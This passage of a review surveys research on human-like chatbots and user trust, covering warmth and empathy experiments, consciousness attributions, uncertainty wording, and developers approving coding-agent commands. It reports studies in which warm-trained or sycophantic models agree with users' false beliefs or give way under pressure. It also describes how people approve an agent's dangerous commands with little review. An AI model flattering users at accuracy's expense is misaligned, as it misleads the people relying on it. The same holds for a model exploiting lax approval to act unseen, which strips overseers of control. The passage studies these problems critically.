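The human-likeness of a chatbot that runs on a large language model lies in the same sentences that answer the user's question, not in a separate layer. For example, someone who asks about a rash might get the reply "I'm sorry, that sounds miserable. I'd see a doctor if it spreads." This reply combines the first person, sympathy and medical advice. (ELIZA also wrote "I", but its replies contained nothing a user could rely on.) An experimenter can instruct the model to be less friendly, but it may then also drop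 a caveat, shorten an explanation or sound more certain, and any of these changes could affect trust.

*The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (Peter, Riemer and West, 2025) cites research suggesting that recent models often write more persuasively and empathetically than people. The models are also good at inferring a user's traits from text and at imitating conversation, although they have no real empathy or social understanding. "Anthropomorphic" here describes how well a system imitates people, and a user can notice the imitation without believing the system has a mind.

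In an article for general readers, *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (2025), the same three researchers imagine a machine whose replies are so empathetic and well timed that users would not realise it was artificial, and suggest it may already exist. The article, published by the University of Sydney, adds that companies are making their products more human-like. ChatGPT, for example, has a voice mode and often asks follow-up questions to keep a conversation going. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a choice of personalities. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted using the model to feel like "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence".

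Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues write in *All Too Human?* that the effects of human-like AI are often benign, but warn that users may form emotional connections to it. None of this shows that people trust a chatbot's answers more because it writes like a person. OpenAI's phrase also combines friendliness and expertise, which could affect trust very differently.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

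Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied these qualities separately. They had 115 people, with an average age of 21, type questions to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. Everyone knew it was an AI. Each person discussed one of four topics: biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships.

For 58 of the participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, they set its cognitive empathy (working out what another person thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each participant had two exchanges with the chatbot at each of the nine combinations of levels, and rated it from 1 to 7 after each pair. That makes 2,070 exchanges in total, though each rating followed only two replies of at most eight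 sentences.

The table shows how much the average rating rose when a quality went from minimal to maximal.

| Quality | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Competence | Not significant | 2.31 | 3.02 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | Not significant | Not significant | 0.27 |

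Competence had the largest effect on trust but no significant effect on human-likeness. Waytz and colleagues had argued that people trust a machine more when it seems to have a mind, because they associate thinking with competence. If this were the main reason people trust chatbots, a change that greatly increased trust should also have made the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but no more trustworthy. Ratings of human-likeness are therefore a poor substitute for ratings of trust, and making a chatbot seem less human will not necessarily make people trust it less.

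When participants said how human-like they found the chatbot, they could have been judging its writing style or whether it seemed to have a mind. Its competence may have had little effect on how human-like it seemed because real people often give poor answers too.

Going from the minimal to the maximal level of the instructions raised perceived competence by 2.97 points and perceived warmth by 2.83. These changes are too similar to explain why competence had a larger effect on trust. Trust rose by about 0.78 points for each point of perceived competence and by about 0.21 for each point of perceived warmth.

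Warmth may also have increased trust partly by making the chatbot seem more competent. The warmer chatbot seemed 0.40 points more competent. At 0.78 points of trust for each point of competence, that accounts for about 0.31 of the 0.60 points that warmth added. This rough calculation suggests that friendliness alone contributed little to stated trust.

The result for cognitive empathy is even less clear. Instructing the chatbot to show more of it raised perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, whereas instructing it to show more affective empathy raised perceived cognitive empathy by 0.46. The cognitive empathy instructions raised perceived competence by 0.80. A chatbot that tries to take the user's point of view may give more relevant answers, and participants may have trusted it more for that reason.

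The instructions also pose a problem because they defined warmth partly as "trustworthiness" and competence partly as "confidence". A model following the first definition might produce replies that sound more trustworthy, which would make a rise in trust unsurprising, while one following the second might sound more confident without being more accurate. Kadambi and colleagues did not report how accurate the replies were, so their results cannot show whether trust depended on the quality of the replies or on how they sounded.

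Most of the gains also came from the step between minimal and medium. Raising competence from minimal to medium added 1.97 points of trust, while raising it from medium to maximal added only 0.34. Raising warmth beyond medium had no significant effect on trust or human-likeness. The experiment mainly compared a cold or inept chatbot with an acceptable one, so its results are less useful to a company choosing between two good ones.

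Kadambi and colleagues conclude that the most human-like systems were "both capable and kind". Their analysis does not support the "capable" part, since competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, either alone or in combination with warmth. The topic of conversation did have an effect. In the warmth and competence group, people discussing relationships or lifestyle rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 4.09, compared with 3.32 for those discussing history or biology, but again their trust did not differ significantly.

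These trust results all come from one question, "To what extent do you trust this AI?" Participants didn't have to act on the AI's answers and faced no consequences if an answer was wrong. The experiment therefore measured stated trust, and how much people relied on the AI might have followed a different pattern.

The same limit applies to a study by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues, which let 60 people set a chatbot's personality. Participants used eight sliders, for qualities such as decency, vibrancy and subservience, and could change one slider at each turn of the conversation. Participants found the chatbot more human-like and reported greater trust. Someone who has just moved a slider knows why the chatbot has become livelier, so an illusion about its character doesn't obviously explain the greater trust. Participants also valued the control, and people may trust a tool more when they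 can adjust it.

### Attributing consciousness to ChatGPT

A user can find a chatbot warm without believing that it feels anything. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could have subjective experience. About a third said it definitely did not, while the rest attributed at least some degree of subjective experience to it.

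Colombatto's statement in a University of Waterloo press release that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality" is too strong. Participants rated ChatGPT on a scale from 1 (clearly has no conscious experience) to 100 (clearly does), and anyone who chose 2 or more counted towards the two thirds. The average was 25.56. When Colombatto and Fleming asked the same question in a study with Jonathan Birch a year later, 57 percent chose more than 1, but half of all participants chose 6 or less. Many people seem to have been unwilling to rule out consciousness, but far fewer thought it likely.

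People who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Colombatto thought the survey demonstrated "the power of language", because conversation alone can make people think an agent has a mind. But the survey did not vary how much anyone talked to ChatGPT, and people who already find it mind-like may choose to use it more. A 2023 experiment by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone is better evidence, since as few as three answers from ChatGPT led people to attribute greater mental capacities to it.

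*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey about dialogues with language models, in which reflecting on its own thinking and expressing emotion did more to make a model seem conscious than appearing knowledgeable did. This agrees with the finding that competence did not make a chatbot seem more human. In the survey, the same cue made some respondents more inclined to see consciousness and others less inclined, so an average effect can hide opposite reactions.

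*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* includes autobiographical references and self-reflection, such as "I might be wrong", among the cues that can make a chatbot seem conscious. Unlike a picture of a doctor, which adds no information to an answer about diabetes, "I might be wrong" may help the user judge the answer. A developer who removed the phrase to make a chatbot seem less conscious could also remove a useful warning.

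People with technical knowledge can still believe that a system using human-like language has a mind. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, an internal conversational system, was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google rejected the claim.

### Attributed minds and advice-taking

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined whether people who attribute a mind to ChatGPT also follow its advice. Unlike most research on this topic, it measured both stated trust and behaviour.

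The analysis covered 410 American adults. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia or Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, the participant saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. These choices actually came from people who had done the task earlier, so the researchers controlled them completely. Before or after the task, participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and of 20 other mental states.

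The ratings of the 20 mental states fell into two groups, intelligence (such as memory, planning and reasoning) and experience (such as happiness, fear and guilt). Participants attributed more intelligence (59 out of 100 on average) than experience (12).

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT changed their answers to match its advice more often, while those who attributed more experience to it did so less often. The link with intelligence was strong, but the link with experience was weaker and only just reached significance in the planned analysis (p = 0.042). It was clearer when the researchers analysed each decision separately.

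Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people treat intelligence as a sign of accurate answers and may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased. Believing that ChatGPT can feel resentment gives a person little reason to prefer its estimate of Germany's population, but it might make ChatGPT's advice about grief or a quarrel more attractive. The task included no such personal questions, so the negative link between attributing emotions to an AI and trusting it may hold only for factual questions.

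These are correlations across participants, and nobody experimentally varied how emotional or intelligent ChatGPT seemed, so other differences between participants could explain part of the pattern. For example, people who often used social AI applications such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took its advice less often. Whatever leads someone to use a companion app might affect both.

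Ratings of consciousness, from a single question, had a slightly negative correlation with advice-taking (−0.10). The evidence for a negative link was inconclusive, but the evidence against a positive one was strong, since the data were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Colombatto and colleagues point out that people's idea of consciousness may mix intelligence with experience, so their opposing effects could roughly cancel out.

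### Stated trust and behaviour

People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they did not take its advice more often. If the study had included only the question about general trust, it would have seemed to confirm that believing a chatbot is conscious leads people to trust it too much.

The two results can both hold because stated trust in general had a correlation of only 0.41 with advice-taking. That accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in behaviour, so a belief could be linked to one measure and not the other. The general question also covered every kind of advice that ChatGPT might give. When the question was about the countries task, stated trust predicted advice-taking better (0.58), and its correlation with consciousness was only 0.11. Stated trust and behaviour may therefore have differed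 partly because the general question was broader than the task.

Colombatto and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which an agent's human-likeness affected people's stated trust more than their behaviour, which depended more on the accuracy of the advice. The diabetes app is a partial exception, because the doctor's picture increased older adults' reliance without changing their stated trust.

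Advice-taking in the countries task measures how willing people were to follow ChatGPT, but not whether they were right to. Participants' first answers were correct 62.7 percent of the time and the advice 62.5 percent. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one was right. Because the two were about equally accurate overall, the advice was right in about half of the disagreements, and always switching would have produced about the same score as never switching. Participants switched in 58 percent of disagreements, and their accuracy rose to 63.1 percent, which was not a significant change.

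The experiment also did not test human-like language. Participants saw only a choice of country, without "I", sympathy or explanation. If they attributed a mind to ChatGPT, they did so because of its reputation, the researchers' introduction or their own earlier use. The result is easier to interpret because the advice was equally plain for everyone, but chattier advice might have affected people differently.

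### Voice, pronouns and product descriptions

Other researchers changed specific features of a system's language or presentation. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) studied whether people who attribute human qualities to a system also trust the information it gives. They had 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 interact with a simulated language model that answered either in text alone or in text and speech. A simulated model can give the same information in both versions, which avoids the main difficulty with real models.

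*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment with 1,530 adults, also varied whether the system called itself "I" or "The system". It compared four generations, and the youngest, aged 18 to 26, had consistently lower responses for both speech and pronouns. This resembles the preprint's finding of politeness to computers only in older adults.

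A generation's average rating doesn't show how strongly it responds to a cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that young adults rate the "I" version at 4 and the "system" version at 3, while older adults rate them at 6 and 5. The young adults are more sceptical of both versions, but the word "I" raises the rating by one point in both groups. To show that young people are less susceptible to the word, a study would have to find a smaller gap between their two ratings than between those of older adults.

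Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, varied only the wording of product descriptions. They randomly assigned 954 people to read about two fictitious AI systems in either human or technical terms. For example, participants might read that a program "understands" a letter or that it classifies the letter's text. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems when the descriptions used human terms.

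The sample was large enough to make this null result informative. If the two groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would have had about an 87 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The doctor's picture had increased students' stated trust by more than four times that much. The study could still have missed a smaller effect, or effects that cancelled each other out. The combination of product and type of human wording seemed to matter more than human wording in general. Inie and colleagues suggest that "anthropomorphism" covers several things that may affect different groups differently.

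Readers of a product description also have no conversation to respond to and no advice to accept or reject. The result is good evidence that replacing "understands" with "classifies" in a brochure will have little effect on stated trust, but it does not show whether the same change in a chatbot's own replies would alter what people do.

People's beliefs about a system before they use it may matter more. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave people different beliefs about the same conversational agent before they talked to it. Such beliefs can make the agent seem more trustworthy, which is again a measure of impressions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) extends this to beliefs about a system's mental capacities.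 If calling a chatbot a companion mainly makes people think that it has feelings, the countries task gives no reason to expect them to follow its factual advice more often.

### Links to the earlier experiments

The two most detailed of these studies, by Kadambi and colleagues and by Colombatto and colleagues, make little direct use of the early work on automation. Neither cites Lee and Moray. Both rely on later research, which they report with mixed accuracy.

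Kadambi and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues to link competence to trust. The citation fits, because the meta-analysis found that a robot's performance was among the strongest influences on trust. They also cite Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory for the claim that people more readily anthropomorphise systems that seem competent and warm. But neither competence nor warmth is among the theory's three factors, and Kadambi and colleagues' own experiment found no significant effect of competence on human-likeness.

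Colombatto and colleagues cite the driving simulator study as showing that people trust a car more when it has a name, gender and voice. That was the study's conclusion, but they do not mention that much of the effect came from how calm people stayed in a crash.

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues say Nass proposed that users attribute human characteristics to computers. This matches his 1992 talk, but he and Moon rejected that explanation in their 2000 review.

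Lee and Moray's operators lost trust when a controller failed and partly regained it later. In the countries task, people took slightly more advice in the second half than in the first (59.6 against 56.9 percent), even though more than a third of the advice was wrong. This does not show that people forgive a chatbot's errors more easily than a pump's, because the operators could see milk going to waste, whereas the researchers describe no feedback that would have told participants which country was larger.

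Lee and Moray also found that operators chose automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted their own skill. Colombatto and colleagues did not measure participants' confidence in their own answers. A participant who is guessing whether Germany has more people than Colombia may accept advice from almost anyone, but if she is certain, she will keep her answer whatever she thinks of ChatGPT. If people who think ChatGPT is intelligent also tend to be less sure of their geography, self-doubt explains some of the strong link between attributed intelligence and advice-taking. Asking participants to rate their confidence before each piece of advice would separate the effect of self-doubt from that of attributed intelligence.

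## 2023–2026: whether human-like cues indicate reliability, and attempts to correct trust

Trusting a chatbot more because its wording is fluent, confident or warm is a mistake only if those cues are a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. In people, all three are partial evidence of competence. It is hard to talk fluently about an unfamiliar subject, so a pharmacist who can immediately explain why two drugs don't mix has probably studied them. Confidence is informative because most people have some sense of what they know, and those who are often sure and wrong lose credibility. Warmth is weaker evidence of skill, but someone who cares about a listener has a reason to check the facts.

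A cue is evidence of a correct answer only if it accompanies correct answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose pharmacists explain an answer fluently 90 percent of the time when they know it and 30 percent of the time when they are guessing. If a customer starts out 50 percent sure that her pharmacist knows the answer, a fluent explanation should make her 75 percent sure. But a language model might write fluently 99 percent of the time whether it is right or wrong. If she starts out 50 percent sure that the model is right, its fluency shouldn't change her estimate. If she raises it to 75 percent anyway, she is applying a rule that is sensible for people but doesn't hold for the model.

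### What users can tell from an explanation

When a language model chooses among four options, it assigns a probability to each. Researchers treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, which gives some information about whether the answer is right. Users don't normally see this number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information people can recover from the model's words.

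Researchers gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and short trivia questions to GPT-4o, recorded each model's confidence, and had each model explain its answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a user gives 60 answers an 80 percent chance of being right, and 36 of them (60 percent) are. She gives another 40 answers a 50 percent chance, and 18 (45 percent) are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 percentage points.

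They also measured discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. This measure is close to what Lee and See call resolution.

| Model | Questions | Discrimination by the model's confidence | Discrimination by users' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
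| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but users who read the explanations did only slightly better than chance. Users also had larger calibration errors than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because users overestimated the models' accuracy.

Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Participants used to asking easier questions could reasonably have expected better. But this doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a high general expectation raises confidence in both.

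The participants also knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions. They gave the same answer as the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. A physicist reading an explanation of a physics problem would probably do better. The models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the experiment doesn't show whether readers can more easily spot the mistakes that remain.

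### Longer explanations and expressions of uncertainty

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

People were more confident in the answers when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Across the three models, their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies. A person has to know some mechanics to talk for several minutes about a collision between two carts, but a language model can add 80 words with very little extra computation, so the length of its explanation is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

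Participants were most confident after "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". The researchers had varied the wording independently of the model's confidence, so these results show that people follow the wording even when it carries no information.

The researchers estimated the effect of informative wording by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved. This was a simulation, and no participant used a chatbot whose wording was consistently informative. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Those who learned that an answer was doubtful had only their own knowledge to help them find a better one.

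Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested uncertainty wording with 404 people who answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were also more accurate, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers, though they did not stop doing so entirely. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. First-person speech is a human-like cue, so in this study making the system more human-like reduced overtrust.

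Expressions of uncertainty help users only if they accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and a user looks up every answer that comes with "I'm not sure". If the phrase accompanies 25 of the 30 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, she makes 35 checks and finds 25 errors. If the chatbot instead attaches the phrase to 35 answers at random, she makes as many checks but finds only about 10 errors. She also needlessly distrusts about 25 correct answers and accepts about 20 wrong ones. A developer who adds the phrase to every answer may reduce overtrust, but only by making people doubt the correct answers too.

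### Models trained to be warmer

Uncertainty wording can indicate reliability because developers can tie it to a model's confidence. Warmth could be unrelated to reliability, or it could make answers worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of warmth by comparing five models with warmer versions of each.

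They started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote every reply to be warmer, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers then trained the five models on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models seemed warmer.

Both versions of each model answered questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Depending on the task, the original models gave wrong answers 4 to 35 percent of the time. The warm versions made 8.6 percentage points more errors on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. (The paper's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase in the main analysis was 7.43.)

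The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. In one example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
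| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several analyses, so small differences between them mean little. But they suggest that warmth training does the most harm when a correct answer would contradict or disappoint the user.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. In the most informative control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged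 from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so training on a new style was not enough to cause the warm models' increase in errors.

The researchers also instructed three original models to be warm instead of training them to be. This tended to increase errors too, but less strongly and less consistently.

The results apply only to these ways of making a model warm. Users normally choose between different products, and a warm version of a good model may be more accurate than a cold version of a poor one. But users would be wrong to treat warmth as a sign of accuracy. The study did not measure whether users trusted the warm models' mistakes. It is plausible that they would, since Kadambi and colleagues found that warmer instructions raised stated trust in a different model.

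### Flattering answers

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of accuracy. A user who already believes something false may find a sycophantic chatbot especially convincing. If a friend with independent knowledge agrees with her, that is some evidence that she is right, but agreement from a chatbot that agrees with nearly everyone is not.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people expressed more trust in the ability and integrity of a sycophantic model. They were also 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. That increase appeared whether participants judged a hypothetical conversation or had a live one.

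*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the default version had no special instructions. The table gives results from three automated tests without human participants. In the second, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The third measured how often the model told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault.

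| Version | Correct on knowledge questions, no pressure | Correct after repeated pressure | Cleared both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The knowledge test and the pressure test used different questions, so their percentages are not comparable. The four versions were almost equally accurate when the user expressed no opinion, so someone who asked only neutral questions could not tell them apart by their accuracy. That person would discover the difference only by arguing for something false and later learning that it was false.

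Two hundred people then each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Trust in the objective version averaged 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the default. Participants also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They did not trust the sycophantic versions significantly more than the default.

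The two studies are consistent if flattery increases trust only up to a point. By default, GPT-5.4-mini already took the user's side 71.7 percent of the time in a test where 50 percent would be neutral. Adding flattery to such a model may change trust little, while removing it makes a noticeable difference.

The policy questions in Naveed and Fain's study had no correct answers, and the researchers measured accuracy separately, so participants did not knowingly prefer inaccurate answers. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed. But if people carry the same impression over to factual questions, they will place less trust in the version that best resists pressure than in one that gives in more easily.

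Making a chatbot less agreeable may therefore replace overtrust with distrust, and may also make people less sure of their own opinions. Participants' confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 percent with the default, although the overall comparison among the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance. The study did not assess how well founded the participants' opinions were, so it is unclear whether losing confidence was an improvement.

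### Why experience may not correct trust

Operators in the milk plant experiments adjusted their trust slowly, but they could see how much milk they produced. Chatbot users often get no such feedback.

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user notices only 5 of its 20 mistakes. She will think it was right 95 times. If her trust matches the record she sees, she will overtrust the chatbot by 15 percentage points, and asking more questions won't correct this if she keeps missing mistakes at the same rate.

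Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from language models. Of the 187 who used these models, 68 percent said they had come across such answers, 18 percent said they had not, and 14 percent were unsure. Most of those who had come across them recognised them by the poor quality of the content, which would not help with a false answer that reads well.

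When asked how these experiences had affected their trust, 49 percent reported no change, 20 percent a small loss and 31 percent a significant loss. Ryser and colleagues conclude that people calibrate their trust to the context. Their survey could not establish this, because they did not know how accurate each person's chatbot was. Someone whose trust stayed the same may have ignored the errors or expected them from the start.

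One participant trusted answers fully when errors were acceptable, but only 70 to 80 percent when the answers had to be correct. A chatbot does not become less accurate because the answer matters more, so this participant seems to have been describing how much certainty a decision requires. That is a sensible basis for deciding when to check an answer, but calibrated trust depends on how accurate the chatbot is.

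A few participants apparently lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a false answer. One wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT. So showing people examples of mistakes can reduce overtrust, but a single vivid example may also turn them against a tool that is useful for most of their tasks.

Uneven ability makes the problem worse. A user who has come to trust a chatbot about grammar, after months of having it correct emails, may trust it just as much about drug doses, even if it is right less often about them. Carrying trust from one task to another often works with people because their abilities tend to go together. A doctor who writes clearly about one disease is usually reliable about related ones. But a chatbot may write equally well about subjects on which its accuracy differs widely.

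A chatbot can also change while its name stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that a major AI company withdrew an update to its chatbot's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. Someone who had learned how far to trust the earlier version would have had to learn again, perhaps without knowing they needed to. The developer may not discover the problem from standard tests either, since most of the warm models did about as well on them as the originals.

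### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Programmers who use one often have to approve a command before the agent runs it. This resembles supervisory control, with the agent working out the steps towards the programmer's goal.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even careful code review can miss such actions, because an agent might read a file of passwords or delete data while writing a good program and leave no trace of either in the finished code.

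The 61 percent includes anyone who routinely approves just one type of action, and some types may be harmless, so the figure does not necessarily indicate carelessness. The sample was also unrepresentative, and people may describe their own habits inaccurately. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study that found a gap between how code reviewers intended to work and how they worked.

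Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, but the approval rate alone does not show this. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 percent.

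A test with planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic reports that a research company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, so by that definition the testers' approvals are weak evidence about trust. But low stakes alone don't explain why the testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, because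 the stakes were just as low at the start. The repetition probably mattered, unless the testers who received many requests were less careful to begin with.

Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

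Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary, which is how supervisory control is supposed to work. Interruptions might also rise for other reasons. A user who has turned off permission requests can only stop the agent by interrupting it, whereas a new user can refuse the next request. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

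Frequent interruptions also do not show that users would notice a dangerous command. Users interrupted most often to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can closely follow the program's development and still miss a command that deletes a backup.

The same pattern appeared earlier in industrial automation, where operators in the milk plant who trusted the automation more also monitored it less. Wu and colleagues found that the independence developers gave their agents varied more by person than by activity, much as John Lee's operators differed in whether they leaned towards automatic or manual control. Most developers said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervision mentally demanding. Automation leaves people with the difficult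 job of checking it, as Bainbridge argued.

Programming agents also differ from pumps. A pump does one thing, and its operator can learn what a normal reading looks like, whereas a programming agent can issue hundreds of different commands in a day, and the user may never have seen the next one. The pump operator can often correct a wrong flow, but a programmer may be unable to recover a deleted file.

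Routine requests and a long run of harmless commands could be enough to explain these approvals without human-like cues, as they might be with any other machine. Making an agent's language less human-like would therefore do little to help a programmer who no longer reads the requests. Fewer requests, each worth reading, and actions she can undo would help her more. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more independence, more than half of the responses were requests for limits on agents, ways to observe their work, or ways to reverse their actions. Such measures reduce the harm from misplaced trust even if people's trust does not become better calibrated.

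### Telling users that they face a machine

Lawmakers have instead concentrated on disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person in the circumstances.

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, requires companies to give clear notice that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose this even if a reasonable person would not be misled. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

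China introduced rules for human-like AI services in 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to tell users prominently that they were interacting with AI, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

These notices can prevent a user from mistaking a chatbot for a human friend or adviser. They are not designed to tell her how often its answers are right. (The EU Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to state their accuracy in the instructions for use, but most general chatbots are not in that category.)

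Knowing that a system is AI has not been enough to calibrate people's trust. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments knew they were judging a language model's answers but still overestimated its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The experiments had no comparison group that believed the answers came from a person, so they cannot show whether knowing the source reduced the overestimate or increased it.

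Disclosing that advice comes from a machine could raise or lower trust, depending on what users expect of machines. Suppose someone expects 77 percent accuracy from a person and 93 percent from a machine, as Dzindolet's students did, and gets advice that is right 80 percent of the time. She underestimates its accuracy by 3 points if she thinks it comes from a person, but overestimates it by 13 points once she learns that it comes from a machine. Someone who expects little of AI might instead lose trust after disclosure and reject good advice.

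A more useful notice would give the system's accuracy on the kind of question the user has asked. This is harder to provide than a label, because the developer would have to measure accuracy for each kind of question, and again after every update. Ibrahim and colleagues' results show that even this figure might not apply when a user mentions being sad or states a false belief.

### The case for human-like design

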